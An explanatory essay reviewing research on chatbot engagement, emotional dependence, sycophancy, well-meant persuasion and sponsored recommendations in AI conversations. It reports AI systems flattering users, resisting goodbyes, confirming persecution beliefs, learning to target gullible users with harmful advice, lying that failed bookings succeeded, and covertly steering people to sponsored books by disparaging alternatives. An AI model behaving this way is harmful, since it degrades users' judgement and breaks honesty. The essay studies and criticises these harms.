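*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Chai's developers used to make their chatbot more engaging. To avoid paying people to rate replies, they took their training labels from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply is labelled 1 if the user writes again and 0 if the conversation stops there. A separate model learns from these labels to estimate the probability that the user will write again, given the conversation so far and a possible reply. The chatbot then drafts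 several replies (four in one test), and the app sends the one with the highest estimate. In live tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

"Sleep well" is usually the last message in a conversation, so the system labels it a failure, whereas it labels "Wait, one more thing" a success because that message usually gets an answer. A model trained on these labels could therefore learn to resist goodbyes.

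This is an inference from the method, and the audit gives it only mixed support. Of the five apps that used the tactics, Chai used them least often, though it may have changed its training since 2023. Clinging replies can also come from written instructions or from the character's creator. A user created the companion that threatened suicide, modelling it on a mentally ill character in a book. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine which of these causes produced the replies they recorded. Flourish used none of the tactics, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

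### What a month of conversation does

Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so a delayed goodbye alone does not establish it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. They measured emotional dependence, including distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. After the first week, the average was only 1.45.

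People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and saw less of other people. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

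In the randomised comparisons, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. People assigned personal topics were also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own, again at equal amounts of use. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more human-like design does not necessarily make people more dependent. But comparing people at equal amounts of use may understate the effect of the engaging voice, which people used for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If a design makes people more dependent by getting them to talk longer, this comparison leaves out that part of its effect.

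Averages may also hide the people most affected. For the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated checks on more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most use was neutral or practical, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence.

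Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the design more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which covers warmth, humour, talk about itself and claims to have feelings. They made five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version about either personal matters or politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

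In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the month their desire to seek AI companionship in future was almost 6 points higher. Their emotional and social health was no better. The researchers describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

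The sadness is ambiguous evidence of dependence. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are normally sorry to lose something they value. Their sense of connection and of being understood declined over the same month, and declined faster with the relationship-seeking versions. This is more worrying, because one would expect both to grow in a healthy friendship.

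Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure includes people who talked to the relationship-avoiding versions, and some people would fit the pattern by chance because it depends only on whether two trends went up or down. The difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal instead of political, there was about one more for every 11 people.

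Most effects peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the most intense version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 fell between unmodified Llama and the version with the strongest effects. General assistants may therefore raise the same concern as companion apps. Developers often train them on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing, so the ratings will overstate how much people like that warmth a month later.

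### When a relationship with an assistant is appropriate

Evidence about feelings can't settle which relationships are acceptable. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) address that question in *The Code That Binds Us* with four values drawn from human relationships. A relationship should generally benefit the person, leave room for them to grow, respect their autonomy and, where they rely on the other party, meet their needs with care. They use "appropriate" to mean only "not inappropriate", which leaves adults free to decide what they want from an AI system beyond that minimum.

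Each value has a matching risk. An assistant may harm users directly, for example with dangerous advice. It may also spare them the friction with other people that helps them develop. The risk to autonomy is that someone will exploit users' emotional dependence. Manzini and colleagues place attachment on a spectrum that starts with something like a child's fondness for a toy. At the other end, a person finds it so hard to part with the system that they can no longer decide freely, and others can use their feelings to manipulate or even coerce them. People also depend on each other, but unlike an assistant, a friend who exploits that dependence risks losing the other person's respect.

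Care is at risk because the developer is always a third party to the relationship between user and assistant. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a place on a support programme because their assistant already helps them get around the city. If the developer then withdraws the product, the person loses help they had reasonably planned their life around. People who rely on an assistant for emotional needs face the same risk, as Replika's users found when the company removed features of their companions in 2023.

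The paper recommends that developers not design for emotional dependence, and that they test for it even when they don't intend it. The second recommendation matters more, because training a system the way Chai did could cause dependence that nobody intended. Manzini and colleagues also doubt that accepting terms and conditions once is enough, since new users can't foresee how a relationship will change what they want. They prefer ongoing consent, but without so many requests that they become a burden.

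Reasoning from human relationships has an acknowledged limit. Some people choose an AI companion because it isn't a person, so the lack of mutual vulnerability may be what they want.

### The case for companions

AI companions seem to ease loneliness, at least briefly. To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with an AI companion lowered loneliness by 20 percentage points and 15 minutes with a person lowered it by 19, while watching YouTube or doing nothing did not lower it. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* adds that the loneliest people benefited most, although the relief was temporary without longer use. De Freitas worked on both this research and the farewell study. The two sets of results are consistent, because a companion can comfort someone during a conversation and then pressure them to stay when they say goodbye.

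Over longer periods the benefit is less clear. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. According to PsyPost, loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, though the chatbot improved people's mood. This is good evidence that a willing stranger is better than a chatbot at easing loneliness. But the researchers supplied the stranger, and many lonely people have nobody to text late at night.

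Other findings count against treating companions as inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on companions mixed and notes that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, which may partly explain the association between heavy use and loneliness.

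Adults can also have good reasons for choosing these relationships. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) valued a companion that was always available, asked little of them and spared them the guilt of burdening others. Justice Everywhere's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* points out that a companion lets people try out parts of themselves they would hide from others. If they later talk about those parts with a friend, the companion has supported their autonomy.

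Calling such people dependent can be paternalistic, and the research measures make this easy. Many happily married people would score high on measures such as distress at separation and needing the other person. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) counts seeing an AI as a genuine companion among the behaviours related to overreliance, and finds that it occurs alongside harm more often than the others. That may be a warning sign, but the classification already treats this view as a symptom, when many users would defend it after careful thought. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) even has a category of "fulfilled dependent" users, who had some of the highest scores for problematic use.

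Paternalism is a much stronger objection to stopping adults from having AI companions than to limiting what companies may do to retain users. People who choose a companion haven't chosen to be made to feel guilty whenever they say goodbye, and removing that pressure takes away nothing they asked for. Weijers and Munn add that if these relationships really are valuable friendships, companies may owe users more care, such as warning or compensation before closing a service.

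### Telling chosen attachment from induced dependence

Neither heavy use nor grief shows whether a user's attachment to a chatbot formed freely or through manipulation. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users who lost a companion through an update or shutdown described grief comparable to losing a person, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. Such grief shows how strong the attachment was, but people also grieve for things they loved freely.

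In a better test, researchers would randomly give new users the same companion with or without its teasers, its hurt remarks and its training for longer conversations. If both groups were equally attached after six months, those features would not be the cause. If the group with the features used the companion far more but liked it no better, that would be strong evidence of induced dependence. The users should be new because a preference instilled by the design may outlast it.

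Carroll and colleagues' check compares the time people spend with the time they wanted to spend. It could also cover the relationships they want to protect. A voluntary week-long break would show whether people can stop when they choose to, which questionnaires about sadness don't measure. After the break, the company could tell users what it had trained the system to do and ask whether they still wanted it. Regulators also need this kind of evidence, because to enforce China's ban on inducing dependence, someone has to decide when a company has done so.

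No single result would be decisive. Someone may badly miss a companion during the break even if choosing it was a good decision, just as people miss their friends. Someone else may approve of the training only because it has shaped their judgement. For the sleepless user, it would help to know whether they phoned their sister more often once the assistant stopped responding coldly when they said goodbye.

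## When users welcome the influence: flattery and persuasion for their own good

One evening the sleepless user snaps at their sister on the phone and later tells the assistant about it. "You were exhausted," it replies, "and you were right to protect your evening." The user likes this answer and puts off apologising. On another night, the user asks only how to fall asleep, but also says that a phone company is hiding proof that its masts keep people awake. The assistant argues against the theory for ten minutes, and the user ends up doubting it.

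Research on flattery and on persuasion suggests that a user's approval is a poor guide to whether the influence in either reply is acceptable. If approval were the test, the first reply would be fine and the second would be suspect.

### How training on ratings rewards agreement

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, comes partly from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's models are trained. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the developers score them with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. They then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Which signals they choose, and how much weight they give each one, affects how the model behaves.

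An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the model drafts two replies about the sister, an honest one that suggests an apology and a flattering one that says the user did nothing wrong. The honest reply scores two points higher on a signal for sound advice, and the flattering reply scores three points higher on a signal for user approval. If sound advice has 70% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 1.4 points to 0.9. At equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.0, and the developers train the model to flatter users without having asked for flattery.

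Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on the 28th. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

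Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and none of the company's pre-launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was unlikely to catch a model that pleased people too much.

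### What flattering advice does to judgement

Most early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France." In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied approval of the user's own conduct, which is harder to detect because it can come with disagreement. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the model both contradicts and flatters them.

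The researchers gave eleven models three sets of questions and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They also approved of 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

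The human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so the 49% appears to be an average gap in percentage points. The rates also leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which left about 885 of the 3,027 replies per model for general requests for advice. The models approved too readily when they took a side, but on most general requests for advice they didn't take a side.

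Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on people. Some participants received advice that approved of their behaviour, and others received advice that criticised it. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored on seven-point scales.

| What participants did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Read advice on an imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
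| Read similar advice, supposedly from a person or from an AI system | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for more advice.

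A warm style did not significantly change how much the advice swayed people's view of the conflict. A chatbot could drop every human-like cue and still mislead users by approving of whatever they did. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral advice for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore show the difference between the effects of approval and criticism, but not how much of that difference is due to flattery. In the third experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

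Even so, such flattery fits the definition of manipulation as influence that degrades a person's decision-making. People ask for advice partly to learn what they have missed, and the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. Even if users know this about chatbots in general, they may not notice it when one takes their side against a sister.

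### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which means the conversation had features that make such effects likely.

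One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations such as coding help, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the conversation may distort | Example for the sleepless user | Severe potential | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
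|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms that the neighbours keep them awake on purpose | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The assistant rules that the sister is "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The assistant writes a message cutting off the sister, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

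Severe cases are rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving beliefs alone. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sycophantic approval was the most common way of distorting beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. In some of the worst conversations, Claude answered stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built on each confirmation. In others, people sent romantic partners or relatives messages Claude had drafted, then came back to say that the words hadn't been their own and that they regretted sending them.

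Regret probably explains much of the pattern in the last column. People who wished they hadn't sent a message rated the conversation lower, but most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it and so had no reason to complain.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, stresses in its own summary of the research that users were not passively manipulated. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. A person can knowingly hand over a decision without losing autonomy, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not a problem in itself. But the request doesn't excuse every answer, because someone who asks "Am I wrong?" wants their case judged, and an assistant that would have said "No" to any version of the story hasn't judged it.

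The researchers saw only single conversations and could not follow users' lives afterwards. Claude models graded the conversations, and the test they passed was lenient because it counted a grade as close if it was within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the habit of giving ratings had changed.

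### Training that singles out susceptible users

The earlier paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored how much worse this could get if developers trained directly on users' ratings. The researchers took a small open model that already had safety training and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played the users.

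In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% had profiles suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. The model learned to encourage the 2% while still giving the others sensible advice. For example, it would tell a sleepless user who seemed independent that drinking to get to sleep is a bad idea, but it might tell one who said they trusted it completely that they deserved another glass.

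Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change, since they don't imitate the few users whom the model treated differently. Adding safety data to the training mix improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers filtered these lies out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of booking.

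These users were simulated and designed to be exploitable, so the results show what training on ratings can produce but not what it usually produces. Later evidence from real products is milder. The GPT-4o update suggests that real ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, though OpenAI noticed within days. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would favour and supplies scores for training. They used 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the reply the model scored highest, from as many as 32 per prompt, did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. This is much weaker pressure than in the simulation, but it also means that this kind of training won't remove the problem.

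Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. In its data, disempowerment potential was more common among vulnerable users. This could be because models target them or because vulnerable people ask for more guidance. None of these later studies tested whether a model in public use treats susceptible users differently.

### Persuasion that people did not ask for

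Well-meant persuasion is in some ways the reverse of flattery, because it challenges what the user believes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it, and 2,190 believers took part in the main experiments. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. A comparison group talked to it about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

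The conversations lasted about eight minutes and reduced belief by around 20% on average. In the first experiment, 27% of believers no longer leaned towards their theory afterwards, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The effect had not faded two months later. Some participants were grateful, including one who called the reply the first they'd had that "made real, logical, sense". Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the approach also works on a much older and more hostile set of beliefs.

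There are good reasons to count this as rational persuasion. The model responded to the evidence each person gave, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true. Belief did not fall significantly among participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, though there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. The researchers concede that each conversation mixed argument with social cues, so they can't be sure that the facts alone reduced belief.

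Participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they were talking to an AI system. But neither they nor the user with the theory about phone masts had asked anyone to change their minds.

### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the facts mostly supported the persuader. Political questions are a harder test, because a model may have to argue for either side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale.

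Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Telling the model to use psychological techniques, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values, was less persuasive than telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

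The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive, so their use of facts and evidence is less reassuring than it sounds. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. It made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average set-up.

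The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It's more likely that people are persuaded by the quantity of evidence, and that a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence. Either way, a person who hears 22 claims in one short conversation can't check them all and has to take most on trust. Users can't count on arguing back, either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a more recent paper, found that AI was more persuasive than a group of experts that included four world champion debaters.

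A well-meaning developer could face the same trade-off. Suppose it trained the sleep assistant by scoring it on how many users kept regular hours. The assistant would probably learn to make many claims about the dangers of poor sleep, and some of them would be wrong.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. Well-meant persuasion can be called paternalistic because whoever sets it up has already decided what the user should believe and treats disagreement as an obstacle. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover values for themselves, and that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, "however well-intentioned" it is.

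One reply is that giving people facts respects their reason, whatever effect the facts have. A doctor who reports a bad test result is not being paternalistic, even if the doctor hoped it would make the patient give up drinking, and it does. It also matters little whether the person asked, since we don't resent a stranger who points out that our brake light is broken. By this standard, the assistant may tell the sleepless user what researchers have found about phone masts and sleep, and where to read more, as long as it drops the subject if the user isn't interested.

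The reply works better for Costello and colleagues' conversations than for the most persuasive political ones. Giving someone facts respects their reason only if the facts are true, fairly chosen and few enough to think about. Facts also settle less than persuaders tend to assume. The assistant can tell the user how a late night is likely to affect them the next day, but whether an hour with a novel is worth it depends on what the user cares about.

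Prior consent can justify more kinds of influence than facts can. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit asks a friend to nag them whenever they reach for a cigarette. The nagging gives the smoker no new reason to stop and works by making smoking unpleasant. Uninvited, this pressure would be manipulative on many accounts. But the smoker chose it after thinking about how they behave during cravings, so the friend is carrying out the smoker's own decision. Similarly, the sleepless user could ask the assistant to badger them at eleven every night until they put the phone down, and to make them feel guilty if they don't.

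Such consent covers only what the person agreed to. A user who asked for nagging about bedtime hasn't agreed to nagging about their sister or to an invented warning about their heart. They could in principle agree to lies, but then they couldn't rely on anything the assistant told them about sleep, including whether the plan was working. Ticking a box at sign-up that allows a company to "encourage healthy habits" is much weaker consent than the smoker's, because the user has chosen neither the goal nor the pressure.

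The hard case is a user who types "Stop, I've changed my mind" at five past eleven. This may be the weakness they wanted help with, or they may really have changed their mind. A longtime friend might be able to tell. An assistant should probably stop at once and ask in the morning whether to resume. The user will lose some sleep, but the alternative is software that overrides a refusal on the assumption that the person doesn't mean it.

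Helping a user sleep better is a weak excuse for exaggerating a danger, partly because almost anyone can claim good aims. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning nearly always cited the user's well-being as grounds for harmful advice. This reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply, but it shows how easily a benevolent justification can accompany manipulation. Exaggeration also harms users. They make decisions with a false picture of the risks, and if they discover that the assistant overstated one danger, they have reason to doubt its true warnings.

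Sharma and colleagues accept that in an acute crisis, a person's immediate safety should come before their empowerment. A few bad nights are far from such a crisis, but when someone is suicidal, an assistant may press them to call for help even if they have said they don't want to. It can usually do so openly and truthfully, so this exception gives little support to deception.

### What satisfaction scores measure

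A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply when they rated it. A thumbs-down is often more useful because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' data, people gave low ratings to conversations that had led them to act against their own values, once they had noticed.

User satisfaction is least informative about false beliefs, because people can't lower their rating for a mistake they haven't noticed. A later rating helps only if they have learned of the mistake in the meantime, and even buyers can stand by a choice that a chatbot steered them into. Averaging hides the problem further, because a model that misleads 2% of its users gets a higher overall score if those users enjoy it.

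A low score is also poor evidence that an assistant has disrespected someone. The smoker may give the nagging a thumbs-down every night but renew the arrangement every Sunday, and the renewal is better evidence of what they want. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the quality of criticism lower than that of flattery, but always by less than one point out of seven, a drop that a company could accept. To find out whether its assistant had helped the sleepless user think about the quarrel, the company could ask them a week later whether they had considered their sister's side and whether the assistant had mentioned it.

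## Selling through a trusted conversation

The sleepless user's assistant might recommend a pillow whose maker paid for the mention. The pillow may be good, and people tolerate paid recommendations almost everywhere else. The same user sees pillow advertisements on the bus and hears podcast hosts read them out, and few people would say these stop the user from choosing a pillow freely. Yet someone who doesn't mind the bus advertisement may well object to the assistant's recommendation. Either that person is being inconsistent, or it matters that the assistant is both adviser and seller.

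*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What changes when the adviser sells

People can usually tell an ordinary advertisement from the content around it. They can scroll past a sponsored search result, block it with software or learn what paid placements look like. They can't skip a sales pitch that is part of an AI model's advice, because the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, add that AI output changes from user to user and has no clear origin. Outsiders can compare a newspaper's reviews with its advertisements, but they may never see the answer a sleepless user got about pillows.

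Defenders of advertising can reply that the objection applies only to some designs. If a company puts its ads in a labelled box under the answer, users can skip them as before. Defenders can also reply, less convincingly, that ads were never very well separated from other content. Many people struggle to identify ads in search results, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge, and film-makers have long used product placement, but this is a poor reason to want more blurred advertising.

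According to the argument from trust, people lower their guard with an assistant. A shopper discounts what a salesperson on commission says about a mattress, but an assistant that helped with a tax form last week seems to have no stake in the sale. People may learn to discount what chatbots say too, as they did with salespeople. That would protect them from bad purchases, but it would also make honest advice less useful, since a user who doubts the assistant about a mattress may also doubt its advice to see a doctor.

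It is also unclear how much of the influence depends on trust. In an experiment that Zac and Gal describe on the website ProMarket, shoppers who used AI chatbots trusted them less than other shoppers trusted ordinary search, but still spent more.

The remaining argument is that users tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine. In an example from Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, a search may reveal that someone wants a hotel, while a chatbot conversation may reveal that they are planning a family holiday on a certain budget, dislike long flights and can't decide between two places. These details can make advertising more useful, since someone with a bad back would rather see an ad for a mattress than one for a car. Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments also suggested that tailoring may not make messages much more persuasive. But conversations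 also show when someone is frightened or exhausted, and a company could time its offers for those moments.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi and colleagues tested how much a chatbot that promotes products can sway people's choices. In two experiments, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

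Some participants used a search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The rest used a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The table compares the five versions of the shop. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

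| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | Told the model to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
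| Covert persuasion | Told the model to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The paper's headline result is that people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with chatbot persuasion as with search placement. This comparison makes the chatbot look especially strong because search placement hardly worked, since its 22.4% rate was not significantly above chance. Comparing persuasion with chat placement is more informative because those two groups used the same interface and only the model's instructions differed. The gap was 34 percentage points, so for about one person in three, instructions they never saw determined whether they ended up with a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

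Only 22.3% of the persuasion group and 14.6% of the covert group reported any bias, even though all participants had agreed to take part in studies that involve deception. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the model favoured. Models that were trying to avoid notice toned down their pitch and persuaded fewer people, but they still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone.

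### The book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. In each group, 30% to 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with a chatbot should have been more likely to take the dollar.

That conclusion seems too strong. The offer tested whether people wanted the book more than a dollar, and most people in every group did not, although the average catalogue price was $7.40. Nobody could swap books, so the offer could not show whether people would have preferred a different one. Someone the chatbot steered from an excellent novel to a fairly good one might still happily keep it. The lack of a difference suggests that persuasion did not leave people with books they disliked. In El-Sayed and colleagues'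 terms, there may have been a process harm with little outcome harm.

The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points with chat placement. With search, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Only about a third of participants had initially kept the book, so a 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up.

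This result is relevant to the poster and the pillow. People seem to care little when they learn that a shop put a book at the top of a list, but somewhat more if a conversational adviser favoured it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, which may have encouraged chatbot users to take the money.

### Why labels did so little

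In the labelled version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and every promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. They chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often than the unlabelled persuasion group, a difference that could be due to chance. Labels may still have a modest effect, because Salvi and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect differences of about ten points. The two groups also took part in separate waves two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable. But the labels did not cancel the persuasion, because people who saw them still chose sponsored books about twice as often as people whose chatbot had only placed those books first.

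The low detection score in this group measures how many people said they had noticed any bias or steering. Someone who saw an openly sponsored book may not have called that bias, so the score does not mean that two-thirds of people missed the labels. The researchers similarly suspect that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's advice.

The models' sales tactics suggest another explanation. The researchers sorted them into six ways of praising a book and five ways of playing one down, then checked which were associated with success. The table shows the most important ones. The last column gives the estimated increase in how likely users were to choose a sponsored book when a model used the tactic on all of one kind of book and none of the other, rather than equally on both.

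| Tactic | Where the model used it more | Estimated increase in sponsored choices |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | Sponsored books, by 96 points | Not significant |
| Linking the book to the user's tastes | Sponsored books, by 65 points | 11.8 points |
| Caveats and warnings | Other books, by 55 points | 20.9 points |
| Flat, minimal description | Other books, by 42 points | 18.9 points |

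Playing down the alternatives therefore predicted success better than praise did. Praise may still help, but the models praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, which left little variation to study. The figures are also correlations, and a model might have added more caveats about the other books when a user was already losing interest in them. Still, the finding is plausible, and it makes selling harder to police because outright false claims were rare. An assistant could sell the sleepless user an expensive pillow without saying anything false, by remarking that a cheaper one "may flatten over time" and calling another "a foam pillow".

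The labels may have failed because they were on the book the model was selling, while the model did much of its selling in unlabelled remarks about other books. A user who saw the label and discounted the praise would still have come away with a poor impression of the alternatives. Labelled persuasion might not count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account, since the company discloses the promotion. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition fits better, because a lopsided comparison degrades the user's decision with or without a label.

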